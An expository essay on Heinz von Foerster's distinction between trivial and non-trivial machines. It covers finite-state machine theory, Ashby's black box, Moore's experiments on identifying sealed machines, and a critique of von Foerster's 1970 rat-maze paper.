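# Trivial and Non-Trivial Machines: Heinz von Foerster on Systems Whose Behaviour Depends on Their History

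## Inputs, outputs and internal states

Heinz von Foerster (1911–2002) was an Austrian-American physicist who divided machines into two kinds. A *trivial machine* always gives the same output for the same input. A *non-trivial machine* has an internal state that earlier inputs have changed, so the same input can produce different outputs at different times. He formalized the distinction in 1970. From it he concluded that an observer who sees only a non-trivial machine's inputs and outputs cannot work out its rules. He also concluded that institutions, above all schools, turn people into trivial machines. Both conclusions draw on ideas he took from cybernetics and the automata theory of the 1950s.

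Von Foerster came from Vienna, where he studied technical physics. According to Müller's *A Brief History of the BCL*, he submitted a dissertation at Breslau in 1944 but never received the doctorate because he could not produce the required "Proof of Aryan Descent". In 1948, while working as a technician and radio journalist, he published a small book on memory that interested the American neuropsychiatrist Warren McCulloch. With McCulloch's support, he got a post at the University of Illinois in 1949 and joined the Macy conferences, the yearly meetings at which cybernetics took shape. He opened the Biological Computer Laboratory at Illinois on 1 January 1958, and the US Air Force and Navy became its main funders. The English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby was a professor there from 1961. The laboratory closed in the mid-1970s, after von Foerster retired.

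The mathematician Norbert Wiener defined cybernetics as the science of control and communication in the animal and the machine. Von Foerster (2003), in *Understanding Understanding*, a collection of his essays, described its typical object as a loop in which a motor or muscle acts, and a sense organ registers something and sends signals back to the motor or muscle. Ashby (1956), in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, instead presented cybernetics as a theory of machines that treats "not things but ways of behaving", whatever the machines are made of. His examples of machines include a clock, a culture of bacteria and a pair of courting sticklebacks. Von Foerster used the word "machine" just as broadly. In this vocabulary, calling a child a non-trivial machine means that the child's answers depend on both the questions and the past, without implying that the child is mechanical.

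### The pull-cord light

When someone pulls the cord of a ceiling light in a dark room, the light comes on. When they pull it again in the same way, the light goes off. Saranakomana (1975) used this example in a master's thesis, *Experiments with Finite State Machines*, to show that a list pairing inputs with outputs is sometimes not enough to describe a machine's behaviour. The input is the same each time, so the output must also depend on something else.

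That something is the *internal state*: whatever inside a system, besides the present input, decides its next output and its next state. The *input* is what someone or something does to the system at a given step. The *output* is the part of its response that an observer can record. A *finite-state machine* has finitely many inputs, outputs and internal states, and two rules connect them. The output function gives an output for every combination of input and state. The next-state function gives, for the same combination, the state in which the machine will meet its next input. If x stands for the input, z for the state, y for the output and z′ for the next state, the two rules are

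y = F(x, z) and z′ = G(x, z).

For the light, suppose that at each step someone either pulls the cord or leaves it alone, and then looks at the lamp. Call the two states OFF and ON. The output function is this:

| State before the step | Pull | Leave alone |
|---|---|---|
| OFF | light | dark |
| ON | dark | light |

And this is the next-state function:

| State before the step | Pull | Leave alone |
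|---|---|---|
| OFF | ON | OFF |
| ON | OFF | ON |

The two tables match cell for cell because the lamp's output shows its state. In most machines the output doesn't identify the state, because several states may give the same output.

A state summarises the past, often leaving out most of it. If the light was off at the start, it is on after any odd number of pulls and off after any even number, regardless of their timing. Saranakomana's thesis also describes a machine that reads a string of zeros and ones and prints 1 whenever the number of ones so far is odd. This machine has the same tables as the lamp if an input of 1 stands for a pull, an input of 0 for leaving the cord alone, and an output of 1 for light. Ashby calls such machines *isomorphic*, meaning that a change of labels turns one into the other.

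A trivial machine needs only one table with one row, since its output is a fixed function of the present input. In a lecture for the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, von Foerster (2003) gave the example of a machine that adds two. It returns 7 when given 5, and would still do so after a million years on a shelf.

### Four properties that come apart

In the same lecture von Foerster listed four features for each kind of machine. Both kinds are synthetically determined, but trivial machines are independent of the past, analytically determinable and predictable, whereas non-trivial machines are dependent on the past, analytically indeterminable and unpredictable. (The printed list has "analytically determinable" for both kinds, apparently a misprint, since he argues the opposite about non-trivial machines in the surrounding text.) A machine can depend on its past and still be predictable and analytically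 determinable, as the pull-cord light is, though a quick reading of the lists might suggest otherwise.

It helps to distinguish four properties a machine may have. It is *deterministic* if its input and state together fix its next output and next state. It is *history-dependent* if the same input can produce different outputs depending on what came before. It is *predictable* if someone who knows its rules can predict its behaviour, and *identifiable* if someone who does not know the rules can work them out from its behaviour.

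The light is deterministic, since every cell of its tables holds exactly one entry, and it also depends on history. These two properties are independent. If a worn cord slipped at random on one pull in ten, the light would no longer be deterministic, but its response to a pull would still depend on earlier pulls. The adding machine is deterministic, and its output does not depend on earlier inputs.

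Anyone who has the tables and knows that the lamp is off can easily predict that pull, pull, wait, pull will produce light, dark, dark, light. A long run of pulls can be predicted without going through each step, because the result depends only on whether the number of pulls is even. In a lecture on ethics, von Foerster used the question of whether 3,396,714 is divisible by two as an example of an easy one. He reckoned that it takes less than two seconds to answer, and would take no longer if the number had seven million digits.

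Predicting what a machine will do next requires knowing its present state as well as its rules. Someone who knows both tables but not whether the lamp is on cannot say what the next pull will do. They can find out by looking at the lamp, but when a machine hides its state, working out which state it is in can be a separate task, even for someone who has the full tables.

### Building a machine and working one out

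Synthesis means building a machine from known rules. Anyone who has the light's tables can build one from a ratchet and a metal contact, or from transistors, and will know beforehand how it will behave. Von Foerster called both trivial and non-trivial machines "synthetically determined" in this sense. Analysis means working out the tables of an existing machine from a record of its inputs and outputs. Von Foerster called this the analytical problem, also known as the *identification problem*, and spoke of an abyss between it and synthesis.

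The pull-cord light is very easy to work out by experiment. Suppose a visitor who has never seen one finds it dark. She waits, and it stays dark. She pulls the cord, and it lights. She waits again and it stays lit, then pulls again and it goes dark. Those four steps fill all four cells of each table.

The visitor has, however, assumed that light and dark are the only states. Suppose the maker had fitted a hidden counter that permanently locks the lamp off at the thousandth pull. The machine would then have about a thousand states, each of which would look to the visitor like either ON or OFF. It would still be deterministic, and the maker, knowing the rules and the count, could predict exactly which pull would make it fail. The visitor would write down the same two-state tables as before, and every test would agree with them until the lamp stopped working.

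So a deterministic machine can be fully predictable to its maker and still mislead an outsider. She is misled because many states might lie behind the same appearance and she has made only a limited number of tests. If she knew in advance that the device had only two states, her four steps would be enough to identify it. The word "unpredictable" in von Foerster's list should therefore be qualified by who is predicting and what that person already knows. Dependence on the past does not by itself make a machine hard to predict or identify, so his stronger conclusions have to draw on something more, such as the number of possible machines.

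### Ashby's black box

A *black box* is a system that an observer knows only through its inputs and outputs. Ashby devoted a chapter of his 1956 book to the idea, which he traced to electrical engineering. An engineer is given a sealed box with some terminals to which he can apply any voltages and others where he can observe the results, and he has to deduce what he can about the contents. This sometimes happened in practice, as when a secret, sealed bomb-sight went wrong and someone had to decide without opening it whether to send it for repair or scrap it. Ashby thought the same situation arises for a clinician testing a patient whose brain damage has impaired speech, a psychologist watching a rat in a maze, and a child learning to work a door handle without seeing the latch.

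In his method, the experimenter must first choose which inputs and outputs to use, because any real system has indefinitely many. Her choice can change the kind of machine she finds. For example, if she stands in the corridor and records only the click of the light's cord, the light is a trivial machine on that description, because each pull gives a click and each wait gives silence.

Next she acts on the box and keeps a dated record, which Ashby called a protocol, of the input and output at each moment. While she knows nothing about the box, setting its controls by throwing dice is as defensible as any other plan. Ashby argued that everything she can ever learn about the box must come from re-coding this record. She sorts it by input and checks what followed each observed state. If the same state under the same input always led to the same next state, the box is determinate so far as the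 record shows, and the sorted record is its table.

Often the same recorded state leads to different successors. Ashby gives the example of a pendulum 40 cm long. The experimenter draws it 30° to one side, lets go and notes its angle every quarter of a second, getting 30°, 10° and then 24° on the other side. To confirm the middle step, she releases it from 10°, and a quarter of a second later it is at 3°. The pendulum looks indeterminate because 10° has had two successors, but it was already swinging when it passed 10° the first time and started from rest the second time. When she records angular velocity along with angle, each state has a single successor again. Ashby recommended adding variables in this way until the behaviour becomes regular or, if that fails, looking for regularity in averages. An erratic record may result from chance in the box, but it may equally result from the observer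 leaving out part of the state.

Even a completely successful analysis recovers only a machine's tables, up to a change of labels, and not its wiring. Ashby described a heavy wheel turned through a spring, with liquid dragging on it, and an electrical circuit with a coil, a resistor and a capacitor. With suitable values, the two respond identically to every sequence of inputs, so no test could tell them apart if their middles were covered. He also cited the mathematician Claude Shannon's result that indefinitely many different relay networks can produce any given behaviour. This limit does not affect von Foerster's analytical problem, which is only to find the rules. Mathematical proofs about what an observer can and cannot establish about those rules by experiment appeared in the same year, 1956.

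Ashby's sorting method works when the dials show the whole state of the box, but he also considered what happens when some dials are missing. In the case of the pull-cord light, a person in the room can predict the effect of the next pull by looking at the lamp. A person in the corridor who hears only the cord must know how the lamp started and count the pulls since. Ashby's general rule was that when part of a determinate system is hidden, an observer may be able to restore predictability by taking earlier events into account, and will then say that the system has memory. He concluded that memory is partly "a relation between a system and an observer". His example was a friend's dog that ran to a corner and cringed when a car went past the house. The guest found this inexplicable until the friend told him that a car had run the dog over six months earlier. An observer who could see the dog's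 complete present state could explain its behaviour without knowing about the accident.

Once an observer has chosen a set of inputs and outputs, whether a machine is trivial depends on the machine rather than the observer. It is non-trivial if earlier inputs have changed something else inside it that affects the output. The accident left such a change in the dog, whether or not anyone can find it, while the adding machine keeps no trace of the numbers it added before.

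## What experiments on a sealed machine can establish, 1956–1962

Edward F. Moore, a mathematician at Bell Laboratories, published the proofs of 1956 as "Gedanken-experiments on Sequential Machines" in *Automata Studies*, edited by Claude Shannon and John McCarthy. Calude, Calude and Khoussainov (1996) explain in *Deterministic Automata* that Moore borrowed the word *Gedanken* ("thought") from physics to stress that his experiments were conceptual. His machines are finite-state machines in which the output depends on the state alone, y = F(z). Chang (1963), in *Automata & Sequential Machines, A Survey*, reports a proof that this form and the more general y = F(x, z) can describe the same systems, so the difference matters only for exact counts of tables or steps.

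In an *experiment*, someone feeds a sequence of inputs to a machine and records the outputs. She may fix the sequence beforehand or choose each input based on the outputs so far. A *simple* experiment uses one copy of the machine, while a *multiple* experiment uses several copies, all starting in the same state. Moore asked what such experiments can show when the experimenter has the machine's tables and wants to know its state, and what they can show when she does not have the tables.

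### Telling two states apart

A lamp that flashes only on every fourth pull of its cord has four states, which we can label 0 to 3 by the number of pulls since the last flash. All four look the same between pulls.

Two states are *distinguishable* if some sequence of inputs produces different outputs from them. One pull separates states 2 and 3, because the lamp flashes from state 3 but not from state 2. Separating states 0 and 1 takes three pulls, because the lamp first flashes on the third pull from state 1 and on the fourth from state 0. Moore proved that if all n states of a machine are distinguishable from one another, n − 1 steps are enough to separate any given pair, and that no smaller number is enough for every such machine. To tell a state of one n-state machine from a distinguishable state of another, 2n − 1 steps are enough.

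No experiment can tell certain states apart. Suppose the lamp's counter ran to eight, and the lamp flashed on the fourth and eighth pulls. States 0 and 4 would produce the same outputs for ever, as would 1 and 5, 2 and 6, and 3 and 7. Merging each pair gives back the four-state lamp without changing its behaviour. A machine without such duplicates is called *reduced*. Moore also proved that if a machine can reach every state from every other, a property he called *strongly connected*, its reduced form is unique apart from the names of the states.

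A routine for finding the reduced form starts by grouping the states that give the same output for every input. It then splits any group whose members move to different groups on the same input, and repeats this until nothing more splits. Saranakomana works through a machine whose nine states reduce to five. An experimenter given that machine as a black box can at best recover the five-state tables, because the four extra states make no difference to any output.

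### The final state and the initial state

Someone who knows the flashing lamp's tables but not its state can pull the cord until the lamp flashes. The lamp is then in state 0. They can also work out its initial state from the number of pulls. If it flashes on the second pull, for example, it started in state 2. This run of pulls is therefore both a *homing* experiment, which determines the final state, and a *distinguishing* experiment, which determines the initial state.

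Moore proved that in some machines no simple experiment can determine the initial state in every case, even though every two states are distinguishable. The physicist Karl Svozil gives a small example in *Undecidability everywhere?*. His machine has three states, 1, 2 and 3, and accepts the same numbers as inputs. Each input is in effect a guess at the present state. The machine outputs 1 if the guess is right and 0 if it is wrong, and either way it moves to the guessed state.

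Suppose she guesses 1 and gets 0. The machine was in state 2 or state 3, and it is now in state 1. It will behave the same way whichever state it started in, so no further input can reveal which one it was. If she had guessed 2 first, she could have told 2 from 3, but a wrong guess would have left her unable to tell 1 from 3. She always knows the final state, since it is her last guess.

A second copy of the machine in the same unknown state solves the problem. The experimenter guesses 1 on one copy and 2 on the other, and the two answers together identify the state. Svozil writes more generally in *Computational universes* that the difficulty disappears if the experimenter can discard the used machine and take a fresh copy, but in practice she often has only one.

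Svozil and others have studied the example because it resembles quantum physics, where making one measurement can rule out another. At most four pulls reveal the initial state of the flashing lamp, so Calude and colleagues go too far when they summarise the research after Moore as showing that "it is impossible to determine the initial state of an automaton". Machines whose initial state cannot be determined are unusual, at least when the experimenter has already narrowed it down to two candidates. According to *Automata, experiments with*, in the *Encyclopedia of Mathematics*, for almost all machines with n states, m inputs and p outputs, a fixed sequence of at most log_m log_p n + 4 inputs is enough to tell the two apart. For a machine with a million states, two inputs and two outputs, that is about eight inputs.

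The final state is easier to determine, because every reduced machine has a homing experiment. As long as two candidates for the present state remain, some sequence of at most n − 1 inputs separates them, and the outputs rule out at least one. Repeating this at most n − 1 times leaves a single candidate. Moore counted more closely and showed that the whole experiment needs at most n(n − 1)/2 steps.

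Moore's experimenter could choose each input in light of the outputs so far. In *On the Length of the Smallest Uniform Experiment Which Distinguishes the Terminal States of a Machine* (1958), Seymour Ginsburg asked how long the sequence must be if she fixes it beforehand. His estimates for a machine with n states were slightly below n². T. N. Hibbard proved in 1961 that the exact limit is the same for both kinds of experiment. For machines in general, it is Moore's n(n − 1)/2. Chang found this surprising, since an experimenter who can react to the outputs would be expected to finish sooner.

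These results gave lengths for experiments but did not always show how to design one. Arthur Gill covered design in his textbook *Introduction to the Theory of Finite-State Machines* (1962), which Chang singled out for its thorough discussion of the procedures. Saranakomana, who drew on Gill as well as on Moore, Ginsburg and Hibbard, sets out such a procedure as a tree. The root lists the states the machine might be in, and each possible input has its own branch. At the end of each branch, the experimenter groups the candidate states by the output they would give and notes the state each would move to. For a homing experiment, the experimenter follows branches until every group contains only one present state. For a distinguishing experiment, the experimenter must give up a branch as soon as two different initial states have given the same outputs and arrived at the same state. With Svozil's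 machine, this happens on all three branches after one input, which proves that the machine has no simple distinguishing experiment.

Von Foerster later cited Gill's book to support his claim that some machines are analytically indeterminable. The trees do not solve the identification problem, because they are for an experimenter who already has the machine's tables.

### When nobody knows how large the machine is

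Moore's second theorem shows that no finite experiment can identify a machine if nothing limits what it might be. For any machine and any experiment on it, even one using many copies, there are other machines that would have produced the same record but that a further experiment would distinguish from the original.

The pull-cord light with a hidden counter was one such machine, and no test is long enough to rule out every counter of this kind. Suppose an experimenter starts the flashing lamp just after a flash, pulls the cord 1,000 times and sees 250 flashes, one on every fourth pull. A lamp that locks off after the thousandth pull would give the same record and first differ at pull 1,004. A test of a million pulls would detect that lamp but would miss one that locks off after the millionth. Lee and Yannakakis make the same argument about testing software in *Conformance Testing*, where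 they point out that for any test sequence it is easy to construct a faulty machine that passes.

Her record still proves that the lamp has at least four states, because it includes three dark pulls followed by a flash. With fewer states, the lamp would have returned to an earlier state before the flash and then repeated the same dark pulls indefinitely. *Bell's Theorem from Moore's Theorem* (2012) states the general result that finite observation can give a lower limit on the number of states but never an upper one. An upper limit has to come from another source, such as the maker's drawings.

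She may also have the right tables without being able to prove it. *Diversity-Based Inference of Finite Automata* describes work from 1972 in which Mark Gold showed that an experimenter who can reset a machine can identify it "in the limit", meaning that she keeps revising her tables as results come in and from some point on they are correct. She cannot tell from her record that she has reached that point if she does not know the number of states. Gold showed that she can finish in a finite time if she knows that number beforehand.

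### A known limit on the number of states

Moore had already proved a result of this kind for machines without a reset. Suppose the experimenter knows that the machine has n states, m inputs and p outputs, that it is strongly connected, and that it is reduced. Then she can identify it by a simple experiment of at most

n^(nm+2) × p^n / n!

steps, where n! stands for 1 × 2 × … × n.

The formula can be reconstructed from the earlier results. A next-state table has nm cells, each of which can hold any of n states, so there are n^(nm) possible tables. Each state has one of p outputs, which gives p^n possible output functions. Dividing by n! removes machines that differ only in how their states are named. The experimenter therefore has a finite list of candidates. For each candidate, a homing experiment of at most n(n − 1)/2 steps determines which state the machine must be in if that candidate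 is correct. She can then compare two candidates in at most 2n − 1 steps, and the outputs will rule out at least one of them. The two experiments together take at most n² steps per candidate, and multiplying n² by the number of candidates gives Moore's limit.

For a machine with two states, two inputs and two outputs, there are at most 32 candidates and the limit is 128 steps. With four states and the same number of inputs and outputs, the limit is almost 700,000 steps.

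The machine has to be strongly connected because an experimenter with only one copy may otherwise be unable to return it to an earlier state. For example, a box might have a red and a green button, and the first press might permanently select one of two programs. An experimenter who presses red first will never find out what green would have done, even if she knows exactly how many states the box has. The condition that the machine is reduced is less restrictive, since it only excludes duplicate states, which she could not expect to detect because the difference between them never affects an output.

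Lee and Yannakakis add that the machine must not change during the experiment. A machine that learns or wears out can still meet this condition if its rules change in a regular way, because whatever determines the current rules can count as part of the internal state. But the limit on the number of states must then include these further states, and it may be much larger.

### The combination lock

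An experiment can be finite and still take far too long. In his lecture *Testing, Optimization, and Games*, Yannakakis illustrates this with a combination lock, an example he credits to Moore.

A lock with ten digit keys and a clear key can serve as an example. Each correct digit, entered in order, moves the lock forward by one state. A wrong digit or the clear key sends it back to the start, and the bolt opens only in the last state. A lock with a four-digit code therefore has five states. The experimenter knows all of this except the code. If she presses clear, enters four digits, and the bolt stays shut, she has ruled out one of 10,000 codes. She can't tell how close she was, because the bolt stays shut in every state except the last. In the worst case she must try all 10,000 codes. If the maker chose the code at random, she will need about 5,000 tries on average.

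With d possible symbols at each position and n states, there are d^(n−1) combinations to try. For the ten digits, this grows as follows:

| Digits in the code | States | Codes to try | Time at one code per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 10,000 | just under 3 hours |
| 6 | 7 | 1 million | 11.6 days |
| 8 | 9 | 100 million | about 3 years |
| 10 | 11 | 10 billion | about 317 years |

Each extra digit adds one state to the lock and multiplies the number of possible codes by ten. No order of trying them improves the worst case, because the right code may be the last one the experimenter tries.

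For the lock with five states and eleven keys, Moore's formula gives an upper limit of about 2 × 10³⁹ steps, though 10,000 tries are enough for someone who knows it is a lock. The formula proves that the experiment ends, but it is a poor guide to how long the experiment will take on a particular machine. The lock also proves that no method can avoid exponential growth in the number of steps for every machine.

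A loose limit on the number of states makes testing take much longer. If a machine may have k more states than its design, those extra states could form a lock that hides a fault until someone enters the right sequence of inputs. Yannakakis gives the resulting increase in test length as a factor of d^k, where d is the number of possible inputs. With ten inputs, allowing for three extra states makes the test about 1,000 times as long.

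### What makes identification feasible

If the lock clicked after every correct digit, the experimenter could find the digits one at a time, with at most ten tries for each. A four-digit code would then take at most 40 tries instead of 10,000. The pull-cord light is also easy because the lamp shows which state it is in. Lee and Yannakakis call an output that identifies the current state a *status message*. If it is reliable, a tester only has to try every input in every state and check what happens.

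A reliable reset lets the experimenter return the machine to its starting state after a wrong input, so she can press red on the two-button box, reset it, and then press green. But the lock's clear key is already a reliable reset, and a stranger still has to try every code.

Checking a machine against a known design, which engineers call *conformance testing*, is much easier than identifying it from nothing. Moore raised the problem of conformance testing in his 1956 paper. If the machine has a reliable reset and no more states than the design, on the order of m × n³ steps are enough. For the lock with a ten-digit code, on the order of 15,000 key presses are enough for a tester who has the design, including the code, whereas someone without the design may need ten billion tries.

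Locks are also an extreme case. The general limit for bringing a machine with a million states and two outputs to a known state is about 500 billion steps, but the *Encyclopedia of Mathematics* gives a limit of fewer than 100 for almost all such machines. It also states that no algorithm can identify every machine with an unknown number of states, but that a large share of them can be identified. Many of these results came later. When Chang surveyed the field at von Foerster's university in June 1963, he still counted experiments to identify an unknown machine among the problems that deserved "full attention".

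## The 1970 definition and the rat in the maze

In 1970, seven years after Chang's survey, von Foerster applied the theory of finite-state machines to a question from biology. His paper "Molecular Ethology, An Immodest Proposal for Semantic Clarification" appeared in a book on the molecular mechanisms of memory and learning. Ethology is the study of animal behaviour. Geneticists had traced inherited traits to particular molecules, which made it tempting to look for the molecules behind learned behaviour too.

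Von Foerster thought this search had made no progress partly because of language. We have separate verbs for learning, remembering and perceiving, so we expect the brain to contain a separate mechanism for each. He also noted that people use "memory" in two senses. It can mean an organism's potential awareness of its past experiences, or a change that an observer sees in how the organism responds to similar events. The observer can record this change but cannot share the organism's awareness.

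### Two functions and a special case

Von Foerster took his formalism from Ashby and Gill. Its rules are those of the pull-cord light in a different notation:

y = f_y(x, z) and z′ = f_z(x, z).

The output function is f_y, which von Foerster called the "driving function", and f_z is the next-state function. He called a machine with these two functions "nontrivial". It reduces to a trivial machine, y = f(x), if z never changes or if z has no effect on the output. A doorbell has a constant state, because the button springs back after every press. In a pull-cord light with a burnt-out bulb, the ratchet changes state with every pull, but the lamp stays dark.

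He then rewrote the output function as y = F_z(x), with the state z as a label. For any one value of z, F_z is a fixed function of the input, so the machine behaves as a trivial machine until z changes, when it "becomes a different trivial machine". The two rows of the pull-cord light's output table are two such machines, and the light's next-state table gives the rule for switching between them.

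Von Foerster also asked whether the internal state could be removed from the equations. If a machine's input and output together reveal its state, a record of past inputs and outputs can replace the state z. This works for the pull-cord light, but not for the lamp that flashes on every fourth pull, because its input and output don't reveal its state. He thought a machine's dependence on its past reached back only as many steps as it had states, but the flashing lamp is a counterexample. If nobody touches the cord for a thousand steps, the record of those steps doesn't show how many pulls came before, but that count still determines when the lamp will flash.

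He warned against saying that such a machine has memory. Its present state may serve as a token for the past, but the machine cannot use it to recover what happened.

The formalism does not specify what the machine is, and von Foerster suggested applying it to whole animals, single neurons or molecules. In his example from genetics, copying a strand of DNA into RNA requires only a trivial machine, because each base always produces the same partner. He described protein synthesis as recursive, because each new amino acid joins a chain built in earlier steps. He admitted that finite-state machines are absurd as physical objects, since they would have to run for ever without an energy supply, but thought this did not matter as long as the model was consistent and useful.

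### Eight states and a fork

His main example is a Y-maze, a passage that forks into two arms. The paper mentions only "an experimental animal", but a rat is the usual choice. Von Foerster treated the rat and the maze as two machines, each of which receives the other's output as its next input. The maze is a trivial machine:

| What the rat does | What the maze does next |
|---|---|
| turns left | gives a shock |
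| turns right | gives food |
| shows pain | returns the rat to the fork |
| shows pleasure | returns the rat to the fork |

The rat is a non-trivial machine with eight internal states:

| Input to the rat | Output in states 1–4 | Output in states 5–8 | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| fork | turns left | turns right | the same |
| shock | pain | pain | the next number, with 1 after 8 |
| food | pleasure | pleasure | the same |

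The last column contains what he called a simple survival strategy. The rat changes its state when something hurts and otherwise keeps it.

A rat that starts in state 1 turns left, gets a shock and moves to state 2. The same thing happens on the next three trials, each moving it up one state, until it reaches state 5. It then turns right and gets food, which leaves its state unchanged, so it turns right on every later trial. A rat that starts in state 2 gets three shocks before it turns right, one that starts in state 3 gets two, and one that starts in state 4 gets one. Rats that start in states 5 to 8 turn right from the first trial and never get a shock.

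Psychologists say an animal has reached "criterion" when it performs a task as reliably as the experiment requires. In von Foerster's terms, the experimenter has by then turned a non-trivial machine into a trivial one, leaving two trivial machines interacting.

In the maze example, von Foerster assumed that the shock and the food are inputs to the rat. That is reasonable for an invented animal, but an experimenter would have to check it for a real one. The assumption departs from a caution he gave in the same paper, that what an experimenter regards as a stimulus may not be an input to the animal. He recommended treating the activity of the incoming nerve fibres as the input instead. He later illustrated the point with a story about a Polish psychologist who repeated Pavlov's experiment, in which a dog learns to salivate at the sound of a bell. The psychologist secretly removed the clapper,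 and the dog still salivated when his assistant stepped forward and swung the silent bell, so it must have been responding to something other than the sound.

### Learning curves from rats and urns

If the experimenter does not know which state the rat starts in, and all eight are equally likely, the chance of a right turn on the first trial is 4/8. By the second trial, a rat that began in state 4 has moved to state 5, so the chance is 5/8. The chance then rises by 1/8 per trial and reaches 1 on the fifth.

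If an experimenter trained 800 rats, 100 from each starting state, 400 would turn right on the first trial, then 500, 600, 700 and finally all 800. The group would improve gradually, but each rat would either turn right from the start or turn left every time until a particular shock and right every time afterwards. Nothing in the rats happens by chance, so the fraction turning right on each trial is a probability only for an experimenter who doesn't know which state a rat started in.

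Von Foerster used this example to criticize statistical learning theory, a branch of psychology that described learning in terms of changes in the probability of each response from trial to trial. The American psychologist William Estes was one of its leading figures. Von Foerster objected that the theory's followers rejected or ignored internal states, and so treated the changing probabilities as a basic principle when they were a consequence of changes inside the animal.

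He argued that the theory's mathematics amounts to drawing coloured balls from an urn. Suppose an urn contains two white and two black balls. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back if it is white and discards it if it is black. The chance of white on the first draw is 1/2. If that draw is white, the chance on the second is still 1/2. If it is black, three balls remain and the chance rises to 2/3. The overall chance of white on the second draw is the average of the two, 7/12 or about 58%. Over five trials, the urn compares with the rat as follows:

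| Trial | Chance that the rat turns right | Chance of a white ball |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 62.5% | 58% |
| 3 | 75% | 68% |
| 4 | 87.5% | 77% |
| 5 | 100% | 83% |

For the urn, von Foerster derived the approximation

p(n) = p(n − 1) + θ(1 − p(n − 1)),

where p(n) is the chance of white on draw n and θ is a constant. Each draw closes the same fraction of the remaining gap between p and certainty. He identified this and two related formulas as the basic axioms of Estes's theory, and he had no doubt that animals in such experiments really do produce these curves.

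The eight-state rat does not produce Estes's curves. Its chances rise in equal steps to certainty, whereas the urn's approach certainty without reaching it, because a black ball may always be left. The maze therefore shows only that a deterministic machine with an unknown starting state can appear to learn gradually. Von Foerster needed the urn, which involves chance, to reproduce the curves.

He then asked whether an urn learns. If it does, learning requires no memory, because no trace of the black balls remains once only white ones are left. If it does not, the animals whose curves match the urn's are apparently not learning either. He answered that "an urn is just an urn, and it is animals that learn". The animals had learned to behave in a way that let the experimenter describe them as urns, and the experimenter had learned something about the animals by making them predictable.

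The dilemma is weaker than it looks, because two systems can share a curve and differ in every other respect. The urn also has an internal state, the number of black balls left in it, which changes with each black draw and affects the chances on the next draw. The urn therefore supports von Foerster's complaint about leaving out internal states better than any conclusion about memory.

### What a trained rat can still reveal

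The paper appeared in a book about looking for memory inside trained animals. Von Foerster doubted that anyone could find it there. He argued that training turns an animal into a trivial machine, and nobody would say that a trivial machine has memory. Experiments "whose conceptual design eliminates the quality which they intend to measure" could not, in his view, show whether the animal can appreciate any change in itself.

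Von Foerster's own tables show that the trained rat is trivial only as long as the maze stays the same. If the experimenter now puts the food on the left and the shock on the right, a rat in state 5 turns right, gets a shock and moves to state 6. After three more shocks it is back in state 1 and turns left. A rat that began in state 8 would switch after a single shock. Training has not changed the next-state function, and an experimenter can observe its effect by changing the maze.

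But training has destroyed some information. The rats that began in states 1 to 4 are now all in state 5, so they will respond identically to anything that happens later, and no further test can show whether a rat needed one shock or four. Svozil's guessing machine loses information about its initial state in the same way.

Whether a physiologist could find memory by opening the trained rat depends on what "memory" means. Comparing trained with untrained rats might reveal the physical difference between state 1 and state 5, and nothing in the maze example rules this out. Von Foerster's objection applies to memory as awareness of past experience. But he had already said that no outside observer can share that awareness, so his conclusion follows from his definition, whether or not the experimenter trains the rat. A researcher who uses "memory" to mean a lasting change caused by experience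 can accept the whole example and keep looking for that change.

A later article, *Trivial and non-trivial machines in the animal and in man*, applies von Foerster's ideas to claims that a genetic disposition causes a disease or a kind of behaviour. According to the article, matching genetic findings with observed behaviour neglects recursive processes, in which the results of earlier steps feed into later ones. This objection is a reason to look for the intermediate steps, but it does not show that any particular genetic claim is false.

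Von Foerster proposed that researchers look for whatever inside an organism enables it to make its environment predictable, instead of looking for ways in which the environment makes the organism predictable. The following year he gave the example of agriculture, in which people discovered that if they till the soil now, they will have bread later. To make its environment predictable, an organism must somehow build an internal representation of the regularities around it. The eight-state rat has no such representation. It changes state when it gets hurt and would follow the same table in any maze.

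He sketched a "finite function machine", in which functions change as well as states, to describe organisms that can do more. A rat would be an example if it needed four shocks to switch sides at first but only one after the experimenter had reversed the maze several times, because its next-state function would have changed. Such a machine could use its earlier functions to compute an answer it had not stored. Von Foerster acknowledged that the formalism does not specify any mechanism for this. If the number of functions is finite, the machine is equivalent to an ordinary finite-state machine with more states, because the internal state can include a label for the current function.

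### How many internal states can matter?

The 1970 paper also contains a claim about the number of states that can affect a machine's behaviour. A trivial machine with X possible inputs and Y possible outputs assigns one output to each input, so there are Y^X possible trivial machines. The rat has three inputs (fork, shock and food) and four outputs (left, right, pain and pleasure), which gives 4³ = 64.

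In each internal state, a non-trivial machine acts as one of these trivial machines. Von Foerster concluded that at most Y^X states can matter. Any additional state would have the same output function as an existing one, so it would be "redundant or at least indistinguishable".

His own rat example contradicts this reasoning. States 1 to 4 share one output function: the rat turns left at the fork, responds to a shock with pain and responds to food with pleasure. States 5 to 8 share another, which differs only in that the rat turns right. If states with the same output function were redundant, the rat would have only two states that matter. But if a rat in state 3 and a rat in state 4 each receive a shock and return to the fork, the first turns left and the second turns right. All eight states differ in which way the rat turns or how many shocks it takes to change sides.

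Eight is still less than 64, so the rat stays within the numerical limit, but the flashing lamp exceeds it. If the only input is a pull and the outputs are a flash and darkness, Y^X is 2¹ = 2, but the lamp has four distinguishable states. A lamp that flashed on every thousandth pull would have a thousand. A machine with one input and two outputs can therefore have any number of distinguishable states.

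The mistake is to compare only the next output. Moore's test for distinguishable states covers whole sequences of inputs, and *Equivalence and Redundancy*, a page of engineering course notes, applies the same standard to whole machines. Von Foerster's rule in effect stops after the first step of the routine for finding a reduced machine, because it groups states by their outputs but never checks which state each input leads to. Y^X does correctly limit the number of different trivial machines that one non-trivial machine can act as.

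If we merged the rat's states 1 to 4 anyway, a shock would sometimes make the rat change sides and sometimes not. If the four starting states were equally common, a quarter of the left-turning rats would change sides after the first shock, a third of the remainder after the second, half of those left after the third, and the rest after the fourth. Like Ashby's pendulum, the rat would look indeterminate because its description left out part of its state. Von Foerster found this fault in statistical learning theory, but his own rule for counting states leads to it.

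Von Foerster used the limit to calculate how many machines there could be. With two inputs and one output, each two-valued, there are four combinations of inputs, so the limit is 2⁴ = 16 states. A machine with 16 states could have any of about 2 × 10¹⁹ output functions, and far more next-state functions. In 1970 he took such numbers as a sign of how varied the computations of molecules might be. He repeated the limit in his 1993 lecture for Luhmann, where he used similar counts to argue that an outsider cannot work out how a non-trivial machine operates.

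Correcting the error helps that argument, because the possible inputs and outputs do not limit the number of states that can matter. If they did, an experimenter who knew the inputs and outputs would also know the maximum number of such states, which is one of the requirements of Moore's identification experiment.

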